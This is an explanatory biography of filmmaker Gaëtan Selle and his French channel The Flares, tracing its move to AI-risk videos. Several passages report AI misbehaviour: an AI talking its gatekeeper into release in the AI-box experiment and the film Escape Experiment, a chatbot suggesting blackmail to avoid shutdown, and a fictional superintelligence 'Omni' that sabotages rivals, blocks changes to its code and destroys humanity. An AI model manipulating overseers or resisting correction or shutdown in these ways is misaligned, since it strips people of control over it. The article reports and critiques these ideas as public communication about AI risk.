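# Gaëtan Selle and The Flares: from short films to French-language videos on AI risk

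## Filmmaking, the founding of The Flares and the growth of its audience

Gaëtan Selle is a French-Australian filmmaker and video producer. He co-founded The Flares, a French non-profit that runs a YouTube channel and a podcast of the same name about the future of humanity. For most of its history, the project covered many subjects, from space travel to the food of the future. In 2026, it shifted its focus mainly to the risks of artificial intelligence.

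Selle's work draws on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking how longtermism and existential risk are connected. Humans have been around for at least 200,000 years and could remain for millions more, perhaps for the billion or so years that the Earth stays habitable, but humanity's growing power now puts that future at risk. Selle's work also draws on the ideas of superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, including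 through loss of human control.

Selle worked in film before he began making videos about AI risk. Most of the public information about his career comes from profiles he wrote himself, at different times and for different readers.

### Short films in France, London and Australia

Selle was born in Franche-Comté, in eastern France. According to his IMDb biography, *Gaetan Selle*, when he was ten *The Matrix* made him want to make films, and he began to write and shoot amateur shorts with his friends. The film is about intelligent machines that keep humanity captive inside a simulated world, but the biography doesn't link it to his later work on AI risk.

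Selle began learning professional techniques at 14, according to a biography he wrote during his time in London for *the amazing son of martin*, a Family Film Project festival page about one of his shorts. By then he had made short films, music videos and corporate films, and had worked on every stage of production, from the first idea to distribution. According to IMDb, his skills in filming, editing and post-production led to work for film production companies. He later drew on this range of experience for the YouTube channel, where he did nearly every job himself.

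Selle moved to London in 2014 and worked there for international clients. In 2016 he moved to New Zealand, and later to Australia. His work in these years included documentaries, commercials and short films.

The best outside evidence for Selle's early films comes from the Bibliothèque nationale de France (BnF), the French national library. BnF's *Gaëtan Selle* describes him as a director and screenwriter and lists four films under his name: *Premiers pas* ("First Steps", 2014), *Le formidable fils de la famille Martin* ("The Amazing Son of the Martin Family", 2014), *L'asymétrie du papillon* ("The Asymmetry of the Butterfly", 2016) and *Sa fille* ("His Daughter" or "Her Daughter", 2017). The library connects eight actors with his work, two of whom, Philippe Ohrel and Isabelle Vary, also appear as screenwriters, and it credits Erwan Coïc as a composer. Selle's biographies mention "many short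 films", but the library's catalogue may not include every short he made.

*Le formidable fils de la famille Martin*, which Family Film Project showed under an English title, is an 11-minute science fiction short. Mr and Mrs Martin are completely satisfied with their material happiness, but their son does not meet their expectations, and the story goes back to his conception to explain why. According to the festival's summary, the film explores a single question, "What is a child?" Selle was therefore already using science fiction to pose a philosophical question several years before the YouTube channel took shape.

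Selle's films received more than 10 prizes and 50 nominations, mainly at festivals in France, according to IMDb. In a later profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Selle reports over 10 awards and 80 nominations at international festivals. The two counts are compatible, since films can tour festivals for years. But neither profile names a prize, festival or winning film, so the totals rest on Selle's own account and don't show how selective the competitions were. They do support the modest conclusion that Selle was a working professional with some recognition on the short-film circuit before he became a science communicator.

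### From a group of storytellers to a non-profit

The Flares first appears in Selle's biographies as a group with ties to Enora Studio, an independent film studio that, according to IMDb, Selle co-founded with Marc M. Durand. IMDb describes The Flares as "a group of storytellers" who shared an interest in the future of humanity. At that stage the group produced science fiction, articles, short stories, YouTube videos and podcasts. Selle was still mainly interested in digital series, a format for episodic fiction.

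The exact founding date is uncertain. In a spring 2026 funding application on Manifund, a website where donors back charitable projects, Selle wrote that he had built The Flares to its present audience over "roughly eight years", which suggests a start around 2018. His IMDb biography is loosely consistent with this. It mentions his move to Australia, so it dates from 2016 or later, and The Flares already had videos and podcasts when it appeared. Neither source rules out that the group existed for a year or two before it had much of a channel, and neither shows when it became a legal entity. The IMDb biography describes The Flares as a circle of storytellers, while Selle calls it a French non-profit organisation in his later forum profile.

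It is also unclear who founded The Flares with Selle. His application mentions "the other co-founder", which implies that there were two, but gives no name. Durand is the obvious candidate, having founded the allied Enora Studio with Selle. However, IMDb connects Durand only with the founding of Enora Studio, and the two groups may not have had the same founders.

Selle's later profiles don't mention Enora Studio, and his description of himself also changes. On IMDb he is a director with a strong interest in science fiction. On the Effective Altruism Forum he is a filmmaker "deeply passionate about storytelling, futurism, and effective altruism". His current Manifund profile first describes him as a filmmaker and video producer who raises awareness of the risks of AI, then mentions his short films, television commercials and social media work. Some of this is tailoring, since a funding site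 for charitable projects calls for a different pitch from a film database. But the profiles appeared in the same order as the changes in his projects, so the new emphasis probably also reflects a real shift of interest.

### Video essays, interviews and French subtitles

The Flares has always mixed fiction with non-fiction, but the balance has shifted toward non-fiction. The early group wrote short stories and produced science fiction. By the time of the forum profile, Selle described the output as short documentaries, podcasts and YouTube videos. He later made an animated series on longtermism and a short film about superintelligence, *Escape Experiment*, but the channel's regular output came in two formats.

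The channel publishes video essays, which are scripted and edited videos that each develop a single argument or explanation, and long interviews, which are released as podcasts. A video essay takes far more work because it needs research, a script, images and a good deal of editing, while an interview needs a well-prepared host and a willing guest. In 2025, when Selle had limited time for the channel, he made around ten podcast episodes and one video essay.

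The Flares has covered space, AI, existential risks and sustainability. It chose these subjects because a great deal of material on them exists in English but much less in French, which leaves French speakers who don't know English with few ways to follow the debate. One remedy was to invite English-speaking experts to the podcast and subtitle the whole conversation in French. Subtitling costs less than dubbing and lets viewers hear the specialists themselves instead of a summary, but people who only listen to the podcast still need to understand English.

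By early 2023 this approach had brought in several guests from the small field of existential risk research. Anders Sandberg is a Swedish researcher who studies the far future and human enhancement. Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician by training who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Otto Barten came from outside academic research. His profile on the OECD's AI policy website describes him as a sustainable energy engineer and data scientist who decided that existential risks were even more important than climate change and started the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Through guests like these, the channel covered AI risk years before that became its main subject.

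It was still one of many subjects on the podcast in the spring of 2025, though. The feed of The Flares has five episodes from between April 12 and May 17. Four belong to a numbered series, "Humain, Demain" ("Human, Tomorrow"), which had by then reached number 57.

The first and longest of them, at 100 minutes, was a conversation about the futures of artificial and human intelligence with Laurent Alexandre, a French doctor and entrepreneur who writes about AI. A week later, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston discussed brain preservation as a way to suspend death. Brain preservation rests on the hope that a person's memories and character depend on the physical structure of the brain, so if that structure survives well enough, some future technology might bring the person back. Sandberg returned on April 26 to talk about the far future, superintelligence and a post-scarcity economy,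 in which most goods are so abundant that they cost almost nothing.

On May 10, Syd Lonreiro discussed cryonics, storing the dead at very low temperatures in case later medicine can revive them. The episode's title calls it a "plan B" after death. The last of the five, with Tom Bry-Chevalier, covered alternative proteins, including cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising and killing an animal. That episode was number 61 and was not labeled "Humain, Demain", although it came only a week after number 57. The Flares therefore seems to have numbered at least one other podcast series separately. If so, and if both counts started at one, its catalogue already held more than a hundred episodes.

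Two of the five episodes have AI in their titles, two others are about escaping death, and one is about food. A subscriber in May 2025 could reasonably have seen The Flares as a general futurism channel that often covered AI. Production had also become irregular. Selle released around ten podcast episodes in all of 2025, and about half of them came out in these few weeks.

### Who does the work, and who watches

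Selle writes in his forum profile that he produces videos "together with my team". The 2026 application describes a very small team. Selle sets the YouTube channel's editorial direction, does the research, writes the scripts, finds and interviews guests, and hosts, films, edits and publishes the videos. The other co-founder manages the newsletter, the website and other systems. Outside helpers occasionally take on limited tasks, and there are no other salaried staff.

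Selle is the channel's only producer, which keeps costs low and suits a filmmaker who learned every stage of production early. But it also means the channel's output depends on his free time, because no one else can take over when paid work fills his week. As a result, the channel released only one video essay in 2025.

In spring 2026 the channel had nearly 80,000 subscribers and about 8 million total views, according to Selle's funding application. He had reason to present the channel favourably, but donors could check these figures on YouTube. Several videos had passed 100,000 views. Unless a few had far more than that, most of the channel's views must have come from its less popular videos.

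Over eight years, The Flares gained an average of about 10,000 subscribers and a million views a year, but its growth was uneven. Selle wrote that the channel had "resumed growth" in early 2026, once he was publishing more often, which suggests that it had more or less stalled the year before, when he published little. It then gained nearly 2,000 subscribers in two to three months, or about 650 to 1,000 a month. The average since 2018 is a little over 800 a month, so the new videos had brought the channel back to roughly its usual rate of growth.

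Without subscriber counts from earlier years, it is hard to tell when most of the audience arrived or what drew it in. People subscribed over many years to a project about space, longevity, sustainability and science fiction, and staying subscribed takes no effort. The total of nearly 80,000 subscribers therefore reflects how many French speakers took an interest in the future as The Flares used to present it. Views of the newer videos are a better guide to how many of them wanted to hear mainly about AI risk.

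## From futurism to AI risk, 2021 to 2024

By May 2022 Selle was a member of Effective Altruism France, and by early 2023 he also belonged to a local group in Sydney. He has written that discovering effective altruism inspired him to bring its concerns into his films, but he doesn't say when he discovered it or name a book or person who introduced him to it. His IMDb biography covers science fiction and the future of humanity without mentioning the movement, so his interest in the future probably came first. He must have known the movement's ideas by December 2021, when he won funding for a series on longtermism.

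A longtermist has to ask which developments could alter the whole course of the future, whereas a futurism channel can treat space travel and cultivated meat as equally good subjects. Many people in effective altruism put AI near the top of the list of such developments, but Selle did not do so at once. On what seems to be an earlier version of his Manifund profile, he called himself an "EA aligned video producer" who wanted to raise awareness of longtermism, existential risks and "existential hopes", and he did not mention AI.

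### A longtermist case against suffering

It doesn't come up in Selle's first essay for the movement either. On 21 May 2022 he introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as a longtermist and a French video producer. His post, *The case to abolish the biology of suffering as a longtermist action*, grew out of a podcast interview with the British philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for ending suffering through biotechnology.

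Pearce starts from evolution, explaining in HedWeb's *Abolitionist Project* that unpleasant states of mind exist because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Anxiety and jealousy, for example, pushed people toward behaviour that was advantageous in the ancestral environment. If so, better living conditions alone can never abolish suffering, because people would still inherit the biology that produces it.

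Selle's contribution was to connect this project with longtermism. He had seen longtermists propose three ways to improve the far future: reducing existential risk, changing humanity's trajectory, and locking in good values. He thought Pearce's plan could help with all three.

He gave most space to existential risk. Technology keeps increasing the harm a few people can do, from a sword that kills a handful to a pathogen, engineered by one person in a basement, that could kill billions. Bostrom explored this trend in his paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Mass surveillance might prevent such an attack, but it has its own dangers. Selle proposed reducing the motive instead. He assumed that anyone willing to kill as many people as possible would be delusional or in psychological pain, and gave the example of Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot with a history of major depression who deliberately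 crashed an airliner in the French Alps in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. Selle reasoned that if future people were much happier by nature, fewer would want to destroy the world.

Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for people's tendency to return to a fairly stable level of happiness after good or bad events. Selle wanted to use gene editing to raise that level, so that many more people would have the cheerful temperament that a few are born with today. He accepted that hundreds of genes probably affect temperament, but named several candidates, including SCN9A and FAAH, and expected tools such as CRISPR to make editing routine in embryos or living people.

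The weak point is the link between unhappiness and mass killing, which one pilot can't establish. Most people with depression never hurt anyone, and people have killed on a huge scale for political or religious reasons without being depressed. Gene editing would also have to remove the motive almost completely to make the world safe. If a million people could each make a deadly pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them would is about 63%. Halving each person's chance only lowers that to about 39%. Selle wrote that causing human extinction would become "unthinkable", but elsewhere he predicted only that the share of people willing to do it would fall.

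His other two arguments concerned genes and values. Altering the human germline, the DNA that parents pass to their children, would be a change of trajectory because the effects can last for a very long time, and happy descendants would have little reason to bring the old genes back. On values, Selle pointed out that the World Health Organization already defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", a standard that nobody has ever met. A civilisation that took this definition seriously could adopt the end of suffering as a goal for thousands of years.

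Selle acknowledged the plan's difficulties. He mentioned eugenics and *Brave New World*, doubted that people would agree to it, and conceded that it might come too late for the dangerous period humanity is in now. He wrote that the idea was "very likely deeply flawed", but that he had not come across it in his reading on longtermism.

The post drew eight comments. One commenter argued that machine intelligence will almost certainly replace biological life in the long run, so AI safety probably matters far more to the long-term future than using biotechnology against suffering. The commenter cited Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative* (2016), Tomasik was a little more cautious, writing that machines will likely replace biology within centuries. He added that even if they don't, influencing politics and society may do more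 good than promoting technologies that many rich people already want for selfish reasons.

This objection is hard to answer because it accepts Selle's longtermism. He valued germline editing partly because its effects would last, but they would last only as long as there were humans to inherit them. Making humans happier would also not protect them from an AI whose goals had nothing to do with human moods. The commenter did allow that Pearce's project could help make future AIs safer, through a better understanding of consciousness and of what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant.

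Another commenter attacked the goal itself with a thought experiment in which every sentient being is an algorithm and its suffering is a single number in memory. Suppose someone rewrote the algorithms to halve each number without changing anyone's behaviour. Total suffering would halve, but the commenter asked whether anything would have improved or only the units would have changed. A reader replied that suffering is extremely unlikely to be just a stored number. The commenter answered that anyone who wants to minimise suffering must be able to rank amounts of it, and that whatever can be ranked can be given numbers. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a ranking shows which of two pains is worse without giving any meaning to "half as much".

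Another commenter defined suffering as a felt need to change one's current experience, so removing suffering must change behaviour. People with pain asymbolia feel pain that doesn't bother them, and the commenter would not call that suffering. The commenter noted that this defence probably wouldn't suit Pearce, who treats conscious experience as real in its own right and doesn't define it by what it does. The defence does suit Selle's main argument, which depended on people acting differently once they suffered less.

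Selle did not join these exchanges. In his only comment, he thanked readers for their interest and the further reading, so there is no way to tell whether the objection about AI influenced him.

### Three animated videos for French speakers

While he was writing about genes, Selle was also working on a paid project about longtermism. In December 2021 he had received support for three animated videos in French from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of effective altruist causes that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The funder doesn't usually publish pages about contractor agreements, but its page *Gaetan Selle videos about longtermism* gives the value of the contract as $50,000. If that covered the whole production, each video cost nearly $17,000.

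The money came from a call for outreach projects that would bring more people into the community working to improve the long-term future. Selle described the purpose slightly differently, as producing material related to effective altruism in major languages other than English. The Flares was already doing something similar with its subtitled interviews, but interviews with foreign specialists mostly serve viewers who are already interested. A short animated series written in French could explain the subject from the basics.

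Selle was the creative producer and scriptwriter, and he chose a 2D style. The rest of the team were an illustrator who also did the animation, a sound designer who composed the music, and a voice-over artist. Selle usually films, presents and edits his videos himself. Animation suits longtermism, which is mostly about people who don't exist yet and so can't be filmed.

The work took about 12 months. Selle announced the finished series, which had English captions, on the forum on 27 February 2023. He presented it as a series about longtermism and did not say how much of it dealt with AI. The episodes may well discuss AI, since it is a standard example in longtermist writing.

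It is harder to say whether the series worked. Open Philanthropy wanted more people to take up the cause, and a video can attract plenty of views without persuading anyone to do that. Neither the funder's notice nor Selle's announcement gives figures on the audience or on what viewers did afterwards. The announcement got 20 points and no comments on the forum, but the series was not made for the forum's readers. The contract does show that a major funder in the movement was willing to pay Selle to explain its ideas, and that he could complete a year-long commission.

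### *Escape Experiment* and the AI in the box

In 2023 Selle also shot a short film devoted to AI risk, *Escape Experiment* (*Expérience évasion* in French). Over a single night, an AI whose abilities keep growing tries to escape onto the web. Its creator, a brilliant programmer, is determined to keep it confined, and a janitor gets caught up in the events by chance. ShortFilmWire lists it as a French fiction short of 14 minutes and 45 seconds. Selle crowdfunded its budget of around $3,000, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy's contract provided for each animated episode.

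He took the idea from the AI-box experiment, devised by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who hear that a very intelligent AI could be dangerous often suggest running it on an isolated computer, letting it communicate only through text, and not letting it out. Yudkowsky answered that this containment also depends on the human guard. In describing the experiment, he defended the claim that a greater-than-human mind could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

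Nobody can test this with a real superintelligence, so two people act it out. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who can release it. They exchange typed messages for a minimum time agreed in advance, and the gatekeeper must really take part in the conversation. Before the time is up, the AI player can lose only by conceding. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more.

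Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two runs, against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, as he recorded in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002). Both gatekeepers had expected to hold out, and one didn't think he could give in. Both let the AI out, according to Arepo's forum summary, *AI in a box* (2011).

The two games show that a confident person can be wrong about their ability to resist persuasion. If a human player can persuade them, a far more intelligent machine might find it easier. But the same player won both games, and the rule of secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the winning argument would work on a real guard facing a real danger. Skeptics at the time couldn't see why anyone would lose when they only had to keep typing "no".

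Because of the secrecy, Selle also had no transcript to adapt. He had to invent a way for a superintelligent character to outwit a person, though no writer can think up arguments that only a superintelligence would find. He admitted that a believable version was hard to write, and said some viewers might find his too far-fetched while others might think it didn't go far enough. Using a janitor helps with this problem, because a janitor who walks in on an escape has had no warning, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had volunteered and knew what the other player wanted.

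Selle presented the film on the forum on 10 November 2024, more than a year after shooting it. He acknowledged that the scenario might seem dated to some readers. The AI in the film has to persuade people to let it online, but by then companies were promoting web access as a feature of their chatbots. Selle thought the story was still useful for illustrating human fallibility and psychological manipulation.

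Selle's larger argument was that fiction can complement research on AI risk. He wrote that most discussion of the risk focuses on theoretical models and technical solutions, while a story can reach people emotionally and help them relate to a difficult subject more personally. He had tried to portray the risk authentically while keeping the film entertaining, with some humour, and he accepted that such a short plot needed some creative liberties.

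Those liberties have a drawback that Selle only touched on. A general argument about AI risk doesn't depend on any single scenario, but a film has to choose one, and a viewer who doesn't believe in the escape may dismiss the danger too. Selle asked the forum's readers whether he had depicted the risks accurately and what they thought of storytelling as a method, but nobody replied. The film has 4 points on his forum page, against 38 for the essay on suffering. Forum readers may prefer an argument they can dispute to a link to a film, so the scores are poor evidence of how a general audience would respond to the film.

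Selle told the forum that his dream was to direct or collaborate on a feature film about subjects central to effective altruism, and his current Manifund profile mentions one in development, about a superintelligent AI. In his spring 2026 funding application, *Expanding Francophone awareness of AI safety through The Flares*, he still described the channel's move to AI safety as "recent".

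## Making AI safety the main subject in 2026

Until 2026, Selle fitted the channel around other work. That January, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, gave him $6,000 to fund about one day a week of work on The Flares for six months.

Selle doesn't name the programme behind the grant, but it closely matches the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, which pays creators to explain AI risk. The programme favours people who already have a following and will keep returning to the subject, and it requires them to disclose the support. Figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) suggest that an existing following matters a great deal. The British non-profit ControlAI got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in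 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an outside creator got 1.6 million.

By FLI's standards the grant was small. The institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on digital media, and Selle's share came to $1,000.

### Two months at the Frame Fellowship

The larger boost came from the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco residency for creators who communicate about AI risk. Its organisers chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for the first round, which ran from January to March 2026. The fellowship allowed Selle to work on The Flares full time for two months.

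*AI Safety Communication FRAME Fellowship*, a fundraising page by Sixsmith, another fellow, lists the mentors as Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, and the channels AI in Context, Species and Siliconversations. All four had more subscribers than The Flares. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's impact on society, from workplace automation to catastrophe. The channel's new focus was therefore partly a condition of the support during those two months, though Selle is unlikely to have applied without already being inclined toward the subject.

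The organisers counted more than 260 pieces of content from the cohort in eight weeks, with an estimated 7 million views. Much of the total was probably short clips for social media, since the average of about 24 pieces per fellow is far more than Selle made.

Selle told donors that The Flares had raised "very limited funding" over the previous 12 months, namely the FLI grant and about $500 from crowdfunding and YouTube revenue. This leaves out the value of the fellowship. *The Frame Fellowship*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website, promised flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. Sixsmith nevertheless asked donors for up to $12,500 to cover travel from the Netherlands and living costs, which gives some idea of the expense. Regardless of who paid, the channel's busy start to 2026 must have cost well over $6,500.

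### More videos, and the question of growth

Selle made one video essay and about ten podcast episodes in 2025, then five of each in the first months of 2026. If the 2026 figures cover about three months, he was releasing podcasts at twice the previous year's rate and video essays at twenty times the rate. The extra time most increased his output of video essays, which take more work than podcasts.

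Selle inferred from this, and from the nearly 2,000 subscribers the channel gained in the same period, that full-time work would let him produce more, reach more people and grow the channel faster. More time plausibly leads to more output, but its effect on growth is much less certain, because while Selle had more time he was also concentrating on AI and getting advice from people who ran bigger channels. Any of these changes could have brought in the new subscribers. Rising public interest in AI would also have helped a channel on the subject, even without a fellowship.

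At the fellowship's closing event, Drew Spartz, who runs Species, gave an example of how much can depend on presentation alone. He had made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, but the video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

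Growth after March would have been a better test of Selle's inference. With the fellowship over, he still had one day a week through the FLI grant, and he could keep to the same subject and use what the mentors had taught him. A sharp slowdown would have suggested that the earlier growth depended on the hours he worked. The figures in his application are too early to show whether that happened.

### The video on the METR graph

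Selle's most successful video of the period explained a graph by METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. By spring 2026 the video had about 104,000 views, more than the channel had subscribers, and Selle said the number was still rising. The channel's 2,000 new subscribers amounted to fewer than one for every fifty views of this video.

The METR graph was a good subject for a general audience. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople have shared it repeatedly, and a Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter enormously.

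The graph plots AI models by release date and "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled human. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, many of them in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

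The graph later showed a faster doubling, every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate the horizon grows 8-fold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the graph in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

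People often misread these numbers. A model with a ten-hour horizon, for example, may finish far sooner than ten hours, and people can't trust it with a task of that length because it fails half the time. The figure also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

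The trend is more reliable than any single point on the graph. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The speed of change matters most for a video about AI risk, so Selle's explanation still holds, even though any figures he gave in early 2026 are now far out of date.

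### Guests, and a superintelligence called Omni

Selle's guests also changed. The three he names in his application are Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded; David Krueger, an AI researcher who leads the non-profit Evitable; and Max Winga, who works for ControlAI, one of the Frame Fellowship's partners. Selle cites the interviews as proof that he can get prominent guests and doesn't say what they told him.

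All three guests work for organisations that warn the public about advanced AI, so they represent one side of an ongoing dispute. FLI writes that top AI experts consider the risk of extinction a global priority. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. Both can be true, since a danger can deserve priority without being imminent. But viewers who heard only these three guests would have missed the second view.

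In the application, Selle says little about how AI might cause a catastrophe. The fullest description of such an argument from The Flares comes from a critic, JulienG (2026), who reviewed one of the channel's videos. The review, *L'IA et le mythe du combat ultime* ("AI and the Myth of the Final Battle"), appeared on 7 June 2026 on LinuxFr, a French website about free software. JulienG gives no date for the video, so it is unclear whether it is one of the five essays of early 2026.

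The video follows a superintelligence called Omni. According to the introduction, such an AI has no will of its own, only a mechanism that selects priorities. Omni grows, spreads everywhere and secretly sabotages its rivals. Its one goal is "Valia", a kind of digital pleasure whose composition is unknown to humans. Omni destroys humanity and, much later, leaves for the stars.

JulienG praised the writing and images but objected that the story assumes a single AI. A worldwide system would depend on its communication links. If a link broke, each half might take itself for the real Omni, which engineers call a "split-brain" fault. Omni would also need backups to survive a disaster, and would have to keep its copies in agreement. JulienG conceded that a superintelligence might manage with copies that disagreed slightly. That concession greatly weakens the objection, because copies with roughly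 the same aim could still act together against humans, much as armies can keep fighting with poor communications.

JulienG's doubts about Valia are more fundamental. Many AI safety researchers argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and gather resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The video apparently doesn't mention it. JulienG accepted the reasoning but argued that it leads to extermination only if the goal has no limit and never changes, whereas training gives a model a messy mix of preferences that shift from one version to the next. His argument makes Omni less plausible as a forecast, but it isn't very reassuring, because developers would also struggle to predict what a powerful system with such preferences would do.

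The review also found a contradiction in the plot. To protect its goal, Omni stops anyone from changing its code, yet it designs successors that might not share that goal. Omni could avoid this by checking its successors' goals, but it would then have solved the problem that its human makers failed to solve with Omni.

Selle's short film *Escape Experiment* had the same problem of making a general danger depend on one scenario. But the Omni video did reach a new viewer, JulienG, who had never heard of The Flares until YouTube recommended it and cared enough to write a long reply.

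### The application for $60,000

In spring 2026 Selle asked donors on Manifund, one of the organisations behind the Frame Fellowship, for $60,000 to work on The Flares full time for a year. He promised at least two video essays a month as well as podcast episodes, and hoped to have time for special projects such as a documentary or short films. Most of the money would be his pay, and the rest would go on software, hosting, transcription, subtitles, graphics and occasional production costs.

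The price was in line with the FLI grant, which paid roughly $230 a day for one day a week over six months, or about 26 days. A full-time year has about 260 working days, so $60,000 also comes to roughly $230 a day. Both figures include production costs, so Selle's own pay would be lower. If he made 24 essays, each would cost donors $2,500, with the podcasts included. Open Philanthropy's contract had provided nearly seven times as much for each of his animated videos, though those needed a larger team.

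The schedule also looks realistic. In 2026, before applying, Selle made five essays and five podcast episodes in perhaps 45 to 50 funded days, most of them at the fellowship. At that pace, he would make 26 to 29 of each in 260 days. But he may also have worked unpaid days, and he would no longer have the fellowship's studio or mentors, so the margin is smaller than it seems.

Selle wanted viewers to act on what they learned. He planned to send worried viewers to the website of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, to use its tools for contacting their elected officials. He hoped this would "shift the Overton window", the range of policies that the public and politicians will seriously consider. He added that Europe plays a major role in regulating AI, so a better-informed French-speaking public could influence how governments elsewhere regulate it.

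For a video to affect the law, a viewer has to be convinced, visit the site and write to a French member of parliament, who then has to press the government, because the main European rules on AI are made in Brussels. France is one of the EU's largest members, so its government could influence those rules. But the application includes counts of views and subscribers, not of messages to politicians, and donors had no way to tell whether the earlier videos had prompted any messages.

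### How scarce is French-language coverage?

Selle's main argument for the money was that "very few established creators" make serious, accessible French content about advanced AI risk for a broad audience. At least two French podcasts had covered the subject before 2026.

*Le Futurologue* comes closest to what Selle proposed. Its long interviews have covered deepfakes, emotional attachment to machines, and the existential risk of automation. Part of one episode was about Pause IA's demands and whether a pause is feasible. The podcast covered these subjects so much that its host took a question from someone who thought it focused too much on AI's dangers and too little on its potential.

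*Parlons Futur* ("Let's Talk About the Future"), hosted by Thomas Jestin, is more like The Flares before 2026. Its episode *La superintelligence dans quelques milliers de jours* (2024) started from a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away, and covered whether that was possible and what the risks were. A 12-minute episode in June 2025 was about the existential risk that the three most-cited AI researchers see in the technology. The episodes around it were about humanoid robots, Mars and the war in Ukraine.

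YouTube has bigger counterexamples. Lê Nguyên Hoang's channel Science4All has had about 240,000 subscribers, three times as many as The Flares. Science4All's *De l'IA à la superintelligence* ("From AI to Superintelligence"), the 25th video in a series on AI, explains how a system below human level might rapidly improve into a superintelligence. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) has advised other YouTubers on the subject, and its *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* reports that one of the resulting videos passed 4 million views, half of what The Flares had collected in its history.

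French speakers could therefore already hear about AI risk, sometimes from channels far larger than Selle's. His claim still holds if it is narrowed to say that few French creators with an established audience made AI risk their main subject and published researched video essays on it every month. CeSIA also describes a scarcity of accessible, high-quality material, although it too was asking for money to fill the gap. Its own success suggests that helping large channels make an occasional video is a cheaper way to reach people. But a dedicated channel, unlike a single popular video, can follow the subject as it changes and build on what its viewers already know.

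### Since the spring

It is unclear whether Selle raised the $60,000. His application does not show the outcome, and Manifund returns pledges to donors if a project misses its minimum or the site does not approve it. Selle had written that without the money he would most likely go back to a much more limited part-time schedule. The FLI grant was due to run out in about July.

By then more creators were looking for the same kind of support. *Meet the fellows* introduced 14 new Frame fellows, who spent ten weeks in San Francisco from September to November 2026. In September the Future of Life Institute warned applicants that its decisions were taking longer than usual. It also listed the topics it now wanted most, including scenarios in which people lose control of advanced AI, a topic the Omni video would have fitted well.

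Selle's first feature film, about a superintelligent AI, is still in development. He is seeking funders, producers and collaborators through his Manifund profile, so he does not yet have the money and team to shoot it. The $60,000 would not have changed that, because his application mentions a documentary and short films as possible extras but not the feature, and a full-length film would cost far more than *Escape Experiment* did.
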